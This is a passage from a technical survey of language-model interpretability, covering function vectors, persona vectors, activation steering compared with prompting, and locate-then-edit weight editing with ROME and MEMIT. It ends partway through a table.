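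A function vector is a plain sum of averages, so it also includes whatever these heads write on most texts. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) instead uses the difference between a head's output on the task and its expected output on general text. It selects the heads with the largest difference, without the search by patching.

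### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Both function-vector heads and induction heads use earlier examples in the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that induction heads play a major role in learning from a prompt in general, not only in literal copying. Yin and Steinhardt tested this in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), using 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored each head for induction by its attention on repeated random tokens, and for function vectors by Todd and colleagues' method.

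In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads on one score did not overlap with the top 2% on the other. In the remaining five, the overlap was 5 to 15%. The scores were still related, since the top heads on one typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other.

Ablating induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors. In models with more than a billion parameters, when Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top function-vector heads, accuracy on example-based tasks fell about as little as when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy considerably.

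The selection method favours this result to some extent, because it scores function-vector heads by how much they improve answers on tasks of this kind. Yin and Steinhardt reduced the problem by using different tasks for selection and testing. The earlier work measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and they attribute much of the disagreement to this difference in measure. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as model size increased.

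In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had begun as induction heads, but no function-vector heads became induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may help models develop the more general function-vector mechanism. They did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming.

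### From a description of a trait to a vector

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in July 2025 to automate the search for directions. A researcher describes a trait, such as sycophancy, and a language model writes pairs of instructions, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it. The model under study answers a set of questions under both kinds of instruction. A judge model scores the answers, and the researcher discards any that are incoherent or do not match their instruction. The researcher then averages the residual stream vectors over the tokens of each remaining answer. The persona vector is the difference between the means of the two groups of answers.

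In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) applied the method to OLMo-3-7B at 17 points in its pretraining. They computed the vectors using 20 questions combined with five wordings of each instruction, and tested them on 20 other questions. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although the vector for humour had little effect even at the end. Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the finished chat model, and the main findings held for a second model, Apertus-8B.

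The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, an angle of more than 70 degrees, yet they changed the same trait. A vector can therefore change a trait without being the only direction for it, or the best one.

To monitor a trait, a researcher measures how much of the vector's direction the residual stream contains while the model runs. If the amount is high at the end of the prompt, the reply may show the trait. *Neural Transparency* (2025) uses vectors for 16 traits in Llama-3.2-3B to show people writing chatbot instructions what behaviour those instructions may lead to. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) extends the procedure to 240 traits, with 2,400 answers on each side of every contrast.

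The method fails if a model will not produce examples of the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. When the instruction contained the word "evil", gpt-oss-20b refused to write any positive examples, so there was nothing to average. By contrast, both models already showed all nine traits related to working as an agent, such as resourcefulness, and steering raised their scores only slightly. Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b as the judge and checked its scores against another judge's on only three traits.

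### Contrasts that differ in more than the behaviour

In the two-entry example, both groups had the same mix of lengths. Suppose instead that every flattering reply is long, at (3, 1), and every plain reply is short, at (−1, −1). The difference in means is now (4, 2), and a probe finds the same direction. Length accounts for half of the 4 and all of the 2. Testing on new examples with the same imbalance would not reveal the mistake.

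In practice, the two sets of examples being contrasted can differ in topic, tone or wording as well as length. Persona vectors can pick up these differences because the two groups of answers follow different instructions. Using several wordings of the instructions helps average out the effect of any one wording, but not of anything all the encouraging instructions share.

Testing a direction on prompts with a different form can show whether its effect depends on the original format. Todd and colleagues tried their function vectors in 20 other formats, with no examples in the prompt, and GPT-J's accuracy fell from 57.5% to an average of 40.0%. Without the vectors, it scored 6.2% in those formats, so most of the effect carried over, though it varied considerably between formats. Some vectors also had effects beyond the intended task. The one for translating single words sometimes made the model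 continue the whole sentence in French.

### Recording at the wrong position

*Persona Matters* (2026) computes persona vectors from activations in three ways: averaged over the prompt, averaged over the reply, and at the last token of the prompt. An average over the prompt includes tokens at which the model has processed only part of the instruction or question, and it may mostly reflect the wording there. An average over the reply includes the behaviour itself, but also the words used to express it. At the last token of the prompt, the model has processed the whole prompt but has not yet generated any of the reply, so activations there are useful for prediction only if the behaviour is already determined by that point.

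How well a function vector works depends heavily on the token it is extracted from. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted function vectors at various tokens of a prompt and found that effective ones tended to appear only at the colons just before an answer. A researcher who recorded another token might wrongly conclude that the model has no vector for the task. Failure may also have other causes, since in the same work function vectors never got Gemma 3 models to perform tasks without examples.

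Li and colleagues trained their probes on attention head activations recorded at the end of answers that the model had only read, so the probes detect whether a finished answer is true. The researchers then shifted the outputs of the same heads while the model generated its own answers. Those answers improved, which is evidence that reading and generating an answer have something in common.

### The assistant and its personas as separate features

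The difference in means between a chat model's usual replies and its replies in character would combine everything that changes between the two. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, used sparse autoencoders to separate these changes in Gemma-3-4B-IT. They collected 7,500 ordinary replies, 30,000 replies in the role of a janitor, a teacher, a robot or a dog, and 5,000 short stories. At each of three layers, they recorded features on the tokens between the user's turn and the model's, and on the pronouns "you" and "I".

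The researchers rephrased the instructions, such as changing "You are" to "Respond as", to remove features that only followed the prompt's wording. They kept features at the tokens between turns only if these stayed active in at least 40% of samples. They also dropped features that were rare, equally active everywhere, or had no consistent effect when added to the residual stream. This reduced the number of features at the three layers from 11,755, 31,357 and 26,364 to 108, 225 and 196, respectively.

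The surviving features suggest that a role adds to the usual assistant rather than replacing it. Features for typical assistant behaviour, such as offering help, were active on average in 82% of ordinary replies and 57% of replies in character. One feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and all four roles. In stories, these behavioural features were active at most 2.2% of the time. However, some of them may simply accompany answering a user, since the assistant and the characters in the roles do this but the characters in the stories do not.

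Two features from the earliest of the three layers seem to separate speaking as a character from describing one. Suppressing them made the model sound like an assistant attempting a story. The first was active in 7.7% of ordinary replies and in every sample where the user asked for a story, but in only 20.5% of samples where the model continued an existing story, so it is tied largely to the request. The second was active in all the continued stories. It was also sometimes active in ordinary replies, most often when the user expressed stress (23%) or anger (16%), and the model could then become theatrical without being told to play a role.

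Danilov and colleagues also computed a direction in the stream as the difference in means between ordinary replies and replies in character. They took 11 features that make text more literary and whose suppression restores the assistant's manner. Amplifying any of these features moved the stream along this direction towards the characters, and suppressing it moved the stream towards the assistant. Several features can therefore produce the same movement along one direction. The researchers use the direction only as a measuring scale and don't treat it as the unique difference between the assistant and its roles.

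## Steering by adding a vector: what it does and how well it works

Once researchers have a direction that accompanies a behaviour, they can change how much of it the residual stream contains and see whether the model's replies change. They mostly use two operations. Addition puts a steering vector s into the stream h, multiplied by a strength α:

h ← h + αs

Removal takes out whatever the stream contains along a direction r of length one:

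h ← h − (h · r) r

The four-number example shows the difference. The stream at "cabinet" was (2, 1, 0, 0) with only the embedding, and (2, −1, 2, 1) after the head and the MLP added their outputs. Let s = (0, −2, 1, 0), which separates "are" from "is", α = −1, and r = s/√5, which is s divided by its length. The gap in the table is the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is".

| Stream before | Gap | After adding −s | Gap | After removing r | Gap |
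|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1, 2, 1) | 4 | (2, 1, 1, 1) | −1 | (2, 0.6, 1.2, 1) | 0 |
| (2, 1, 0, 0) | −2 | (2, 3, −1, 0) | −7 | (2, 0.2, 0.4, 0) | 0 |

Addition lowers the gap by 5 in both rows, even in the second, where the model already favoured "is". Removal brings both gaps to zero, so this direction no longer favours either verb. But zero is not always a neutral value. If the stream contains a large amount of r on nearly every text, removing r gives later components vectors that they never receive in ordinary runs.

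An added vector stays in the residual stream, like any component's output, so every later component can read it. Removing a direction r lasts only until a later component writes along r again, so researchers have to repeat the removal at each layer to keep r out of the whole run.

Researchers usually add vectors near the middle of the network. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, searched for the most effective layer for seven behaviours in four chat models. The best layer was between 11 and 16 in the three models with 32 layers, and between 17 and 19 in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28. Researchers differ more on which tokens to add the vector to. Raj adds it from the start of the answer onwards, others also add it to every token of the prompt, and Todd and colleagues added their function vectors only at the last token.

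A value of α is hard to interpret without knowing the typical length of the stream vector. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, added vectors of length one at layer 20 with a strength of 58 in Qwen2.5-7B but 8 in Llama-3.1-8B. For this reason, Raj also reports a relative strength, the length of αs divided by the average length of the stream at that layer.

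### From the added vector to the output

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced the effects of an added vector through Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Their vectors change how often a model refuses requests. They compared a run with the vector to a run without it, much as activation patching compares runs on two prompts. Here both runs process the same tokens, so every difference between them comes from the vector.

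Most patching studies score a single next token, but a steered reply has many. Cheng and colleagues treated each token of the reply as a separate test. They took the logit of the token the steered model would produce and subtracted the logit of the token the unsteered model would produce, skipping tokens on which the two agreed. They then used attribution patching with integrated gradients to estimate how important each connection between components was. The intermediate points in this calculation are runs with the steering vector scaled to one tenth, two tenths, and so on up to full strength.

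To test a circuit, they steered the model but gave every connection outside the circuit its value from the unsteered run. About 10% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect on the logits: 900 of 8,790 in Gemma, 13,500 of 124,441 in Llama and 16,100 of 195,865 in Qwen. These totals include only connections from the steering layer onwards. The connections outside the circuit alone recovered almost none of this effect.

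In Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues also trained two other vectors for refusal. The three vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, yet their circuits overlapped by roughly 90% or more. Each vector kept most of its effect when confined to another vector's circuit, while random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10%. It is unclear whether the shared circuit is specific to refusal or carries almost anything added at that layer, because Cheng and colleagues did not test a second concept, and Li and Subramani found that circuits for quite different tasks can overlap heavily.

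A steering vector could change where heads attend, what they copy, or both. Almost none of the most important connections led into queries or keys, which suggested that the vector mainly changes what heads copy. Cheng and colleagues tested this by freezing the attention patterns. For each new token, they ran the model without the vector, stored its attention weights, and ran it again with the vector and the stored weights. They froze the values the same way. In two further tests, they cut only the vector's direct route into the values or into the MLPs by subtracting a rescaled copy of the vector from their inputs. Without these changes, steering worked as intended in 80 to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the test.

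| Change made during steering | Average fall in success rate (percentage points) | Range across models and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights frozen | 8.8 | 3–15 |
| Values frozen | 64.0 | 47–96 |
| Direct route into the values cut | 47.0 | 17–86 |
| Direct route into the MLPs cut | 45.2 | 23–76 |

So the vector works mostly through OV circuits and MLPs, and much less through QK circuits.

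The direct route into the values has a simple formula. Before a head reads the stream at position j, normalisation divides it by a number cⱼ and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Write γ for the list of these weights and ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication. The head then receives γ ⊙ (hⱼ + αs) / cⱼ. If the vector is present at every position, its direct contribution to the head's write at position i is

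α (Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ / cⱼ) (s ⊙ γ)W_OV

Cheng and colleagues call (s ⊙ γ)W_OV the steering value vector. They write vectors as rows, so the matrix comes last. The steering value vector depends on the head's weights and on s, but not on the text, which only affects the number that multiplies the vector.

This formula also explains part of the freezing result. Attention weights sum to one, so if the divisors cⱼ are similar, the coefficient is nearly the same wherever the head attends. The attention pattern should matter more when researchers add a vector at a single position, because a head then picks up the vector only by attending to that position.

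A steering value vector can be easier to interpret than the steering vector itself. Suppose s is (0, 0, 0, 2), the fourth entry of γ is 0.5, and a head writes (0, −2, 1, 0) times the fourth entry of its input. Then s ⊙ γ is (0, 0, 0, 1), so the steering value vector is (0, −2, 1, 0). By itself, s changes neither verb's logit, since neither depends on the fourth entry. But the steering value vector raises the logit for "are" by 3 and lowers the logit for "is" by 2.

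Similarly, in Gemma, the logit lens gave unrelated tokens for one of the trained vectors, but that vector's steering value vectors in several heads gave words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding". The researchers chose these examples from each head's top 20 tokens, so the full lists are less coherent.

One head in Gemma, head 17.6, pushed the logits away from the steered reply, and its steering value vector gave relevant words only when the researchers reversed its sign. The negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit act similarly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this opposition may be a side effect of superposition. It is not evidence that the model detects the steering, because the head's steering value vector is the same for every text.

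All of this evidence concerns one concept, at one layer per model, in models with two to eight billion parameters. The study also explains little about what the MLPs do with the vector, although cutting its direct route into them weakened steering about as much as cutting its direct route into the values.

### Steering compared with prompting

The simplest alternative to steering a model is prompting, or telling it what to do. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two, along with finetuning, in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The task was to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. The 500 concepts came from automatically written descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features.

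A judge model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0. A model that repeats the concept and ignores the instruction therefore scores 0. The researchers chose the best steering strength for each concept on half of the instructions and scored the method on the other half.

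The table also shows how well each method detected the concepts in text. The score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen text with the concept above a randomly chosen text without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Detection (average over layers) | Steering score, 2B model (layer 10) | Steering score, 9B model (layer 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.698 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT (finetuning of internal vectors) | – | 0.701 | 0.777 |
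| LoRA (finetuning with small weight changes) | – | 0.637 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 (direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.633 | 0.630 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.297 | 0.322 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.177 | 0.191 |
| Probe weights | 0.940 | 0.095 | 0.108 |
| Vector trained only on the desired output | 0.912 | 0.072 | 0.024 |

Prompting steered the larger model far better than the other methods did. In the smaller model, ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, came close to prompting at layer 10 but did less well by comparison at layer 20. Steering with the difference in means worked about three times as well as steering with probe weights, although both methods were equally good at detecting concepts. This agrees with Li and colleagues' result for truthfulness.

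Stronger steering made the answers less relevant with every method. In later layers, it generally also made the concept more prominent, while in earlier layers the concept rating rose at first and then fell.

The comparison may favour prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?* that developers train chat models to follow instructions, so a prompt uses an ability the model already has. The automatic descriptions may also have made the sparse autoencoders look worse, because a feature with an inaccurate description will fail to produce the listed concept.

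### Closing the gap

Better feature selection recovered much of the lost performance. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that the features that respond to a concept in the input usually differ from those that affect the output. Selecting features by their effect on the output nearly tripled their AxBench score in Gemma-2-9B. At layer 31, the selected features outperformed the other methods that act on internal vectors.

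Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The chosen features scored close to AxBench's figure for LoRA but below prompting. But the procedure keeps only the 50 best matches between features and tags for each site and layer, so concepts without a good feature are excluded. The other methods in AxBench did not have this advantage.

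Training the vectors differently also helped. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) introduced RePS, which trains an intervention on preferences between replies instead of on the desired replies alone. RePS narrowed the gap between steering and prompting in Gemma models of four sizes. When used to suppress a concept, it also withstood adversarial prompts that got around written instructions to suppress it.

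Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, started from what prompting does to the residual stream. They ran the model on the same reply with and without the steering prompt and subtracted one set of stream vectors from the other. In Llama-3.2-3B, a prompt that asked for sycophancy changed the stream strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. They therefore made the strength depend on the stream:

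h ← h + α λ(h) s, where λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

If w · h + b is 3 at one token and −1 at the next, the method adds 3αs at the first and nothing at the second. The researchers trained w, b and s to imitate the effect of successful prompts on either the residual stream or the reply. The best versions compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and in tests with personas.

This result depends partly on which side effects count. AxBench checks only relevance and fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also tested knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, truthfulness and safety. It compared 23 methods, including Heyman and Vandeputte's, in the same two Gemma models. No steering method made the concept more prominent than prompting did without also causing more side effects overall. In the 9B model, the all-layer version of Heyman and Vandeputte's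 method raised the concept rating by 1.30 on the two-point scale, but lowered normalised performance on the side-effect measures by 0.12 on average.

Yang and colleagues also found that methods that train the intervention generally offered a better trade-off than methods that only compute a direction from examples. When they gave the models instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, steering often kept its effect on the concept, but the responses lost more relevance and fluency than in English. Steering still has a practical advantage over a prompt, because a researcher can adjust its strength continuously.

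### Examples that move the wrong way

An average score can hide large differences between examples. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-2-7B-chat on 36 sets of questions with two possible answers, each set covering one behaviour or attitude. They computed each vector as a difference in means from 250 examples and tested it on 500 others.

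On average, steering raised the logit of the target answer relative to the other answer. But on about a third of the questions, steering lowered it, an effect Tan and colleagues also observed in 2024. The share ranged from 3% in the most reliable question set to 50% in the least reliable. These figures are not the rate at which steering fails in practice, because a shift in the wrong direction does not necessarily change the model's answer, and most of these experiments used a single steering strength.

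Braun and colleagues could partly predict, from the examples used to build a steering vector, which behaviours it would steer unreliably. Suppose there are two pairs of examples, and subtracting the negative vector from the positive one gives (2, 0.5) for the first pair and (2, −0.5) for the second. The steering vector is the average of these differences, (2, 0), and its cosine similarity with each is 0.97. If the differences are (2, 6) and (2, −6) instead, the average is still (2, 0), but the similarity drops to 0.32. Most of the difference between the answers in each pair is now perpendicular to the steering vector.

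Question sets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. So did sets whose positive and negative examples overlapped less along the steering vector. Researchers can measure both properties before steering.

Changing the wording of the examples helped little. Seven prompt formats produced vectors with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but none was clearly better than the rest, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one format tended to be hard with the others. In a master's thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun argues that one constant shift is too simple for behaviours that the model represents non-linearly. The correlations fit that explanation, but they would also fit the more mundane one that the questions for some behaviours mix several things.

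### New tasks and several traits at once

Even a vector that works on the kind of prompt it came from may fail on other kinds. Subbiah and colleagues used the persona-vector procedure to compute vectors for 36 writing styles in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each style, they chose the layer and strength that expressed it most clearly while keeping the text coherent.

Styles that shape a whole reply, such as bullet points, step-by-step structure and a formal or informal tone, worked best in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format and conditional sentences were among the least effective. A rhyme matters mainly at the end of a line, but the vector is added with equal strength at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte measured uneven strengths under prompting, which suggests one reason why a constant strength is a handicap. Results for some styles also depended on the model. Emojis worked very well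 in Qwen but not in Llama, and the reverse was true of onomatopoeia.

Subbiah and colleagues then used the same vectors while the models wrote summaries and emails. Many styles became much weaker, especially in summaries, although tweet style became stronger. They used a different judge and rating scale for these tasks, so some of the apparent change may come from the scoring. The vectors came from short questions such as how to make good coffee, and the researchers suspect some vectors captured features of those tasks along with the style.

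Applying two vectors together caused further losses. The researchers compared several ways of combining them, with both style and coherence scored from 0 to 100. One method uses the removal formula to take out of the second vector whatever it has in common with the first:

v₂ ← v₂ − (v₂ · r₁) r₁

Here r₁ is the first vector scaled to length one. For example, adding the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) gives (1.6, 0.8), which pushes the first style harder than intended. Removing the second vector's component along r₁ leaves (0, 0.8), and the sum is then (1, 0.8).

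| Method for two styles | Qwen: average style score | Qwen: coherence | Llama: average style score | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared part removed, then added | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Each vector at its own layer | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Average of the two vectors at their tuned strengths | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Average of vectors scaled to length one, at layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

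With every method, the average style score was at least 15 points lower than with each vector alone. Removing the shared part did not prevent this, so overlap between the vectors is probably not the main problem. Later layers are nonlinear, so even two vectors at right angles can interfere there. But the test is imperfect because the researchers could remove the shared part only when both vectors worked best at the same layer. Otherwise, they left each vector at its own layer.

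The last method kept the text coherent partly because it steered the model more weakly. It averages n vectors and multiplies the result by a fixed strength, so each vector gets only 1/n of that strength. With four styles, the text stayed coherent, but the styles became weaker. Most of the methods produced no detectable style, or even the opposite of the intended one, when four vectors were applied at once.

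### The cost to other abilities

Raj measured how far a model can be steered within a fixed limit on lost ability. The study covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, in four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. For each behaviour, Raj chose the layer where steering had the strongest effect, then found the most effective strength that kept accuracy losses within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning (MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag). The limit applied to the pessimistic end of a 95% confidence interval rather than the best estimate.

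Raj then fixed these settings and tested them on new questions. Steering each behaviour both up and down in four models gives 56 cases.

| Permitted loss | Cases with a usable strength | Cases that passed both tests on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

With the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 usable settings still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 stayed within the limit. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because each benchmark had at most 1,500 new questions, and random variation could push the pessimistic estimate of the loss past 1 point even if the model had lost nothing.

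Across all the selected settings, steering shifted the probability of the target answer by about 12 percentage points in the intended direction. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the shift did not come from disturbing the model in general.

Settings chosen to stay within the 3-point limit on three benchmarks still harmed other abilities. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10.2 points. The GSM8K figure is rough because Raj used only 64 problems, and the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases.

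Changes in multiple-choice answers also carried over unevenly to free text. A judge model scored replies from 0 to 4 for each behaviour. Steering against sycophancy lowered its average score from 2.29 to 1.35, and steering towards it raised the average to 2.77. Steering in either direction seemed to increase hallucination slightly, from an average of 1.86 to about 2.08. Raj excluded 12 of the 288 comparisons before scoring because at least one reply in each failed to end within 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, so the scores leave out some of the worst effects on that model.

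Earlier studies cited by Yang and colleagues found that steering for one trait can also affect a model's social biases, truthfulness and handling of harmful requests. Comparing the vectors in advance gives only limited warning of such side effects. Raj steered each of the seven behaviours in turn and measured the other six. The cosine similarity between two vectors weakly predicted whether steering one behaviour would raise or lower the other (rank correlation 0.29), and hardly predicted the size of the change (0.04).

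## Editing weights at a located site

Changes to a model's weights are permanent, whereas a steering vector works only while someone adds it to the residual stream. Researchers have mostly used weight changes to replace single facts, for example to make a model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. In the usual approach, locate-then-edit, they look for the layer where the model retrieves the fact and then change a weight matrix there. This approach assumes that the place where a model retrieves a fact is also a good place to change it.

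### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a form of activation patching called causal tracing. It compares three runs on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the researchers store all the internal vectors. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), so the model usually loses the answer. In the third run, they keep the noise but restore one vector, at one position and layer, to its clean value. The effect of that vector is

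indirect effect = P(answer | noise, vector restored) − P(answer | noise)

On 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of these points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. (One layer's output has little effect alone, so the researchers restored about ten neighbouring layers together in these two tests.)

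Meng and colleagues then restored the stream at different layers while holding the later MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. Restoring the lowest layers no longer had an effect, while restoring higher layers kept most of its effect. So the answer depends on the MLPs between them. This fits the account by Geva and colleagues, in which early MLPs add facts to the subject's vector and later attention heads extract the one needed to complete the prompt. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs store the facts, and conjectured that any of these layers could store any fact equally well.

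### An MLP matrix as a store of keys and values

An MLP first turns its input into a vector k of neuron activations, then multiplies k by a second matrix W and adds the result to the stream. Meng and colleagues treat k as a key and Wk as the value stored under it. (These are not the keys and values of an attention head.) Let the columns of K be all the keys the matrix already serves, and the columns of V their values. If training has made the squared error ‖WK − V‖² as small as possible, then

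W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

An edit should map one key k\* to a new value v\* and disturb the other pairs as little as possible. Write the edited matrix as W + Δ. Its error on the old pairs is

‖(W + Δ)K − V‖² = ‖WK − V‖² + ‖ΔK‖²

The cross term is zero because of the condition above. Only the last term depends on the edit, and with C = KKᵀ it equals tr(ΔCΔᵀ). We have to minimise it subject to Δk\* = r, where r = v\* − Wk\* is the change the edit must make. With a vector μ of Lagrange multipliers, setting the derivative to zero gives ΔC = μk\*ᵀ, so Δ = μ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ. Putting this into Δk\* = r determines μ, and the result is

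Δ = r (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*)

This is a column times a row, a matrix of rank one, so the method is called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Nobody can list the keys a model has stored, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from activations on Wikipedia text.

Suppose W is the two-by-two identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. The key (1, 0) has occurred four times and (0, 1) once, so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. We want the key (1, 1) to give (1, 6) instead of (1, 1), so r = (0, 5). Then C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1) and the denominator is 1.25. Dividing gives the row (0.2, 0.8), and multiplying the column r by this row gives a Δ with rows (0, 0) and (1, 4).

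| Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the one to edit | (1, 1) | (1, 6) |
| (1, 0), seen four times | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1), seen once | (0, 1) | (0, 5) |
| (4, −1), never seen | (4, −1) | (4, −1) |

Most of the error from the edit falls on the rarer key. The total squared error on the old pairs is 4 × 1² + 1 × 4² = 20. If we ignored C and spread the change evenly, Δ would have rows (0, 0) and (2.5, 2.5), and the error would be 31.25. Some error is unavoidable here because (1, 1) is the sum of the two old keys. The last key keeps its value because it is at right angles to (0.2, 0.8).

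### From the formula to an edited fact

To compute the key k\*, Meng and colleagues place each of 50 short random texts before the subject and average the neuron activations at the subject's last token. To find the value, they use gradient descent to search for a vector that makes the model give the new answer when the MLP outputs that vector at the same token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "[subject] is a" close to the original ones. The value is therefore much like a steering vector trained on a desired output, except that the edited matrix adds it mainly when the neuron activations resemble k\*.

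They built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts, to test the method. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of them. The first two columns show how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one. The third shows how often it still gave the true answer a higher probability for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

| Method | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompts | Similar subjects |
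|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |

After the researchers edited the model to make medicine Pierre Curie's field, it wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. It still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, as it had before the edit. Edits carried over best to rephrased prompts when the researchers made them at the subject's last token around layer 18, close to where the effect in causal tracing peaked. They took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

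ROME edits one fact at a time. MEMIT, which the same researchers and Arnab Sen Sharma published later in 2022, can insert thousands together. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, set out the derivation. Let the columns of K₁ be the new keys and the columns of R the changes their values need. The update is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

MEMIT minimises the combined error on old and new pairs, so it no longer forces each new pair to fit exactly. For the single edit in the two-by-two example, it would make only 1.25/2.25, or 56%, of the intended change. Researchers can scale C up to protect the old pairs more, or down to favour the new ones. MEMIT also spreads the change over neighbouring layers. With four layers, the first makes a quarter of the change. MEMIT then recomputes the remainder, and the second layer makes a third of that, the third makes half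 of the new remainder, and the last makes the rest.

### Tracing results and edit success

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. But if causal tracing finds where a model stores a particular fact, it should also predict where that fact is easiest to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For many of these facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit.

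For each fact, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and recorded what fraction of the lost probability each group recovered, taking the highest value over all tokens. They also edited the fact with ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers, separately for each layer. Their main measure of success was the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability:

rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

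The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most other layers. The researchers then used linear regression to find how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained.

| Predictor of the rewrite score | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
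| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, tracing adds 0.1 percentage points. ROME averaged above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation attributed to layer choice probably comes from that one layer. The last layer is a bad place to edit because no attention step follows its MLP, so nothing the MLP writes at the subject's last token can reach the position where the model predicts the answer.

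There is also little variation for tracing to predict when scores are this close to the maximum, but the result held on harder measures. On rephrased prompts, the choice of edited layer explained only 27.9% of the variation in ROME's success, and tracing explained a further 2.4 percentage points. The result also held on a second dataset, in GPT-2 XL instead of GPT-J, and with a localisation method that sets MLP outputs to zero. It held even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

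Inserting a false fact may be too different from what tracing measures, so Hase and colleagues tried four other editing goals, each with ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning.

| Goal of the edit | Variation explained by layer alone (range over four methods) | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
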